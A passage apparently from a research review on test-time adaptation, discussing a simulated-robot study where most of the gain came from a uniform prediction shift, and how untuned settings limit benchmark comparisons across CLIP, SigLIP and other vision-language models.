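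An experiment outside image classification shows how to separate such causes more cleanly. Zou, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *GOALPOST*, studied a simulated robot that plans its actions by predicting their results. Updating the predictor during use raised the robot's success rate by 25.4 percentage points, from a baseline of 34.1%. The update helped mainly by correcting the robot's aim, rather than by making the model better at telling good actions from bad ones. Part of the update shifted the predictions for all candidate actions by the same amount. Adding only this shift to the original model recovered 94% of the gain, and removing it from the updated model left no gain. Random shifts of the same size did not help. In other settings, more of the gain came from the rest of the update.

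Unsuitable settings are the hardest explanation to rule out. Cygert and colleagues showed that settings that work well on one dataset can fail on another, and the same may be true of base models. TTA-VLM's recommended settings come from papers that mostly adapted CLIP. SigLIP was trained with a different loss, which could easily change how confident its predictions are and therefore change the effect of any method that selects copies by confidence. Sheng and colleagues did not retune the methods for SigLIP, CoOp, MaPLe or TeCoA. Their results are a fair guide for a user who applies a published method unchanged, but they don't establish whether a method failed because of its loss or its settings.
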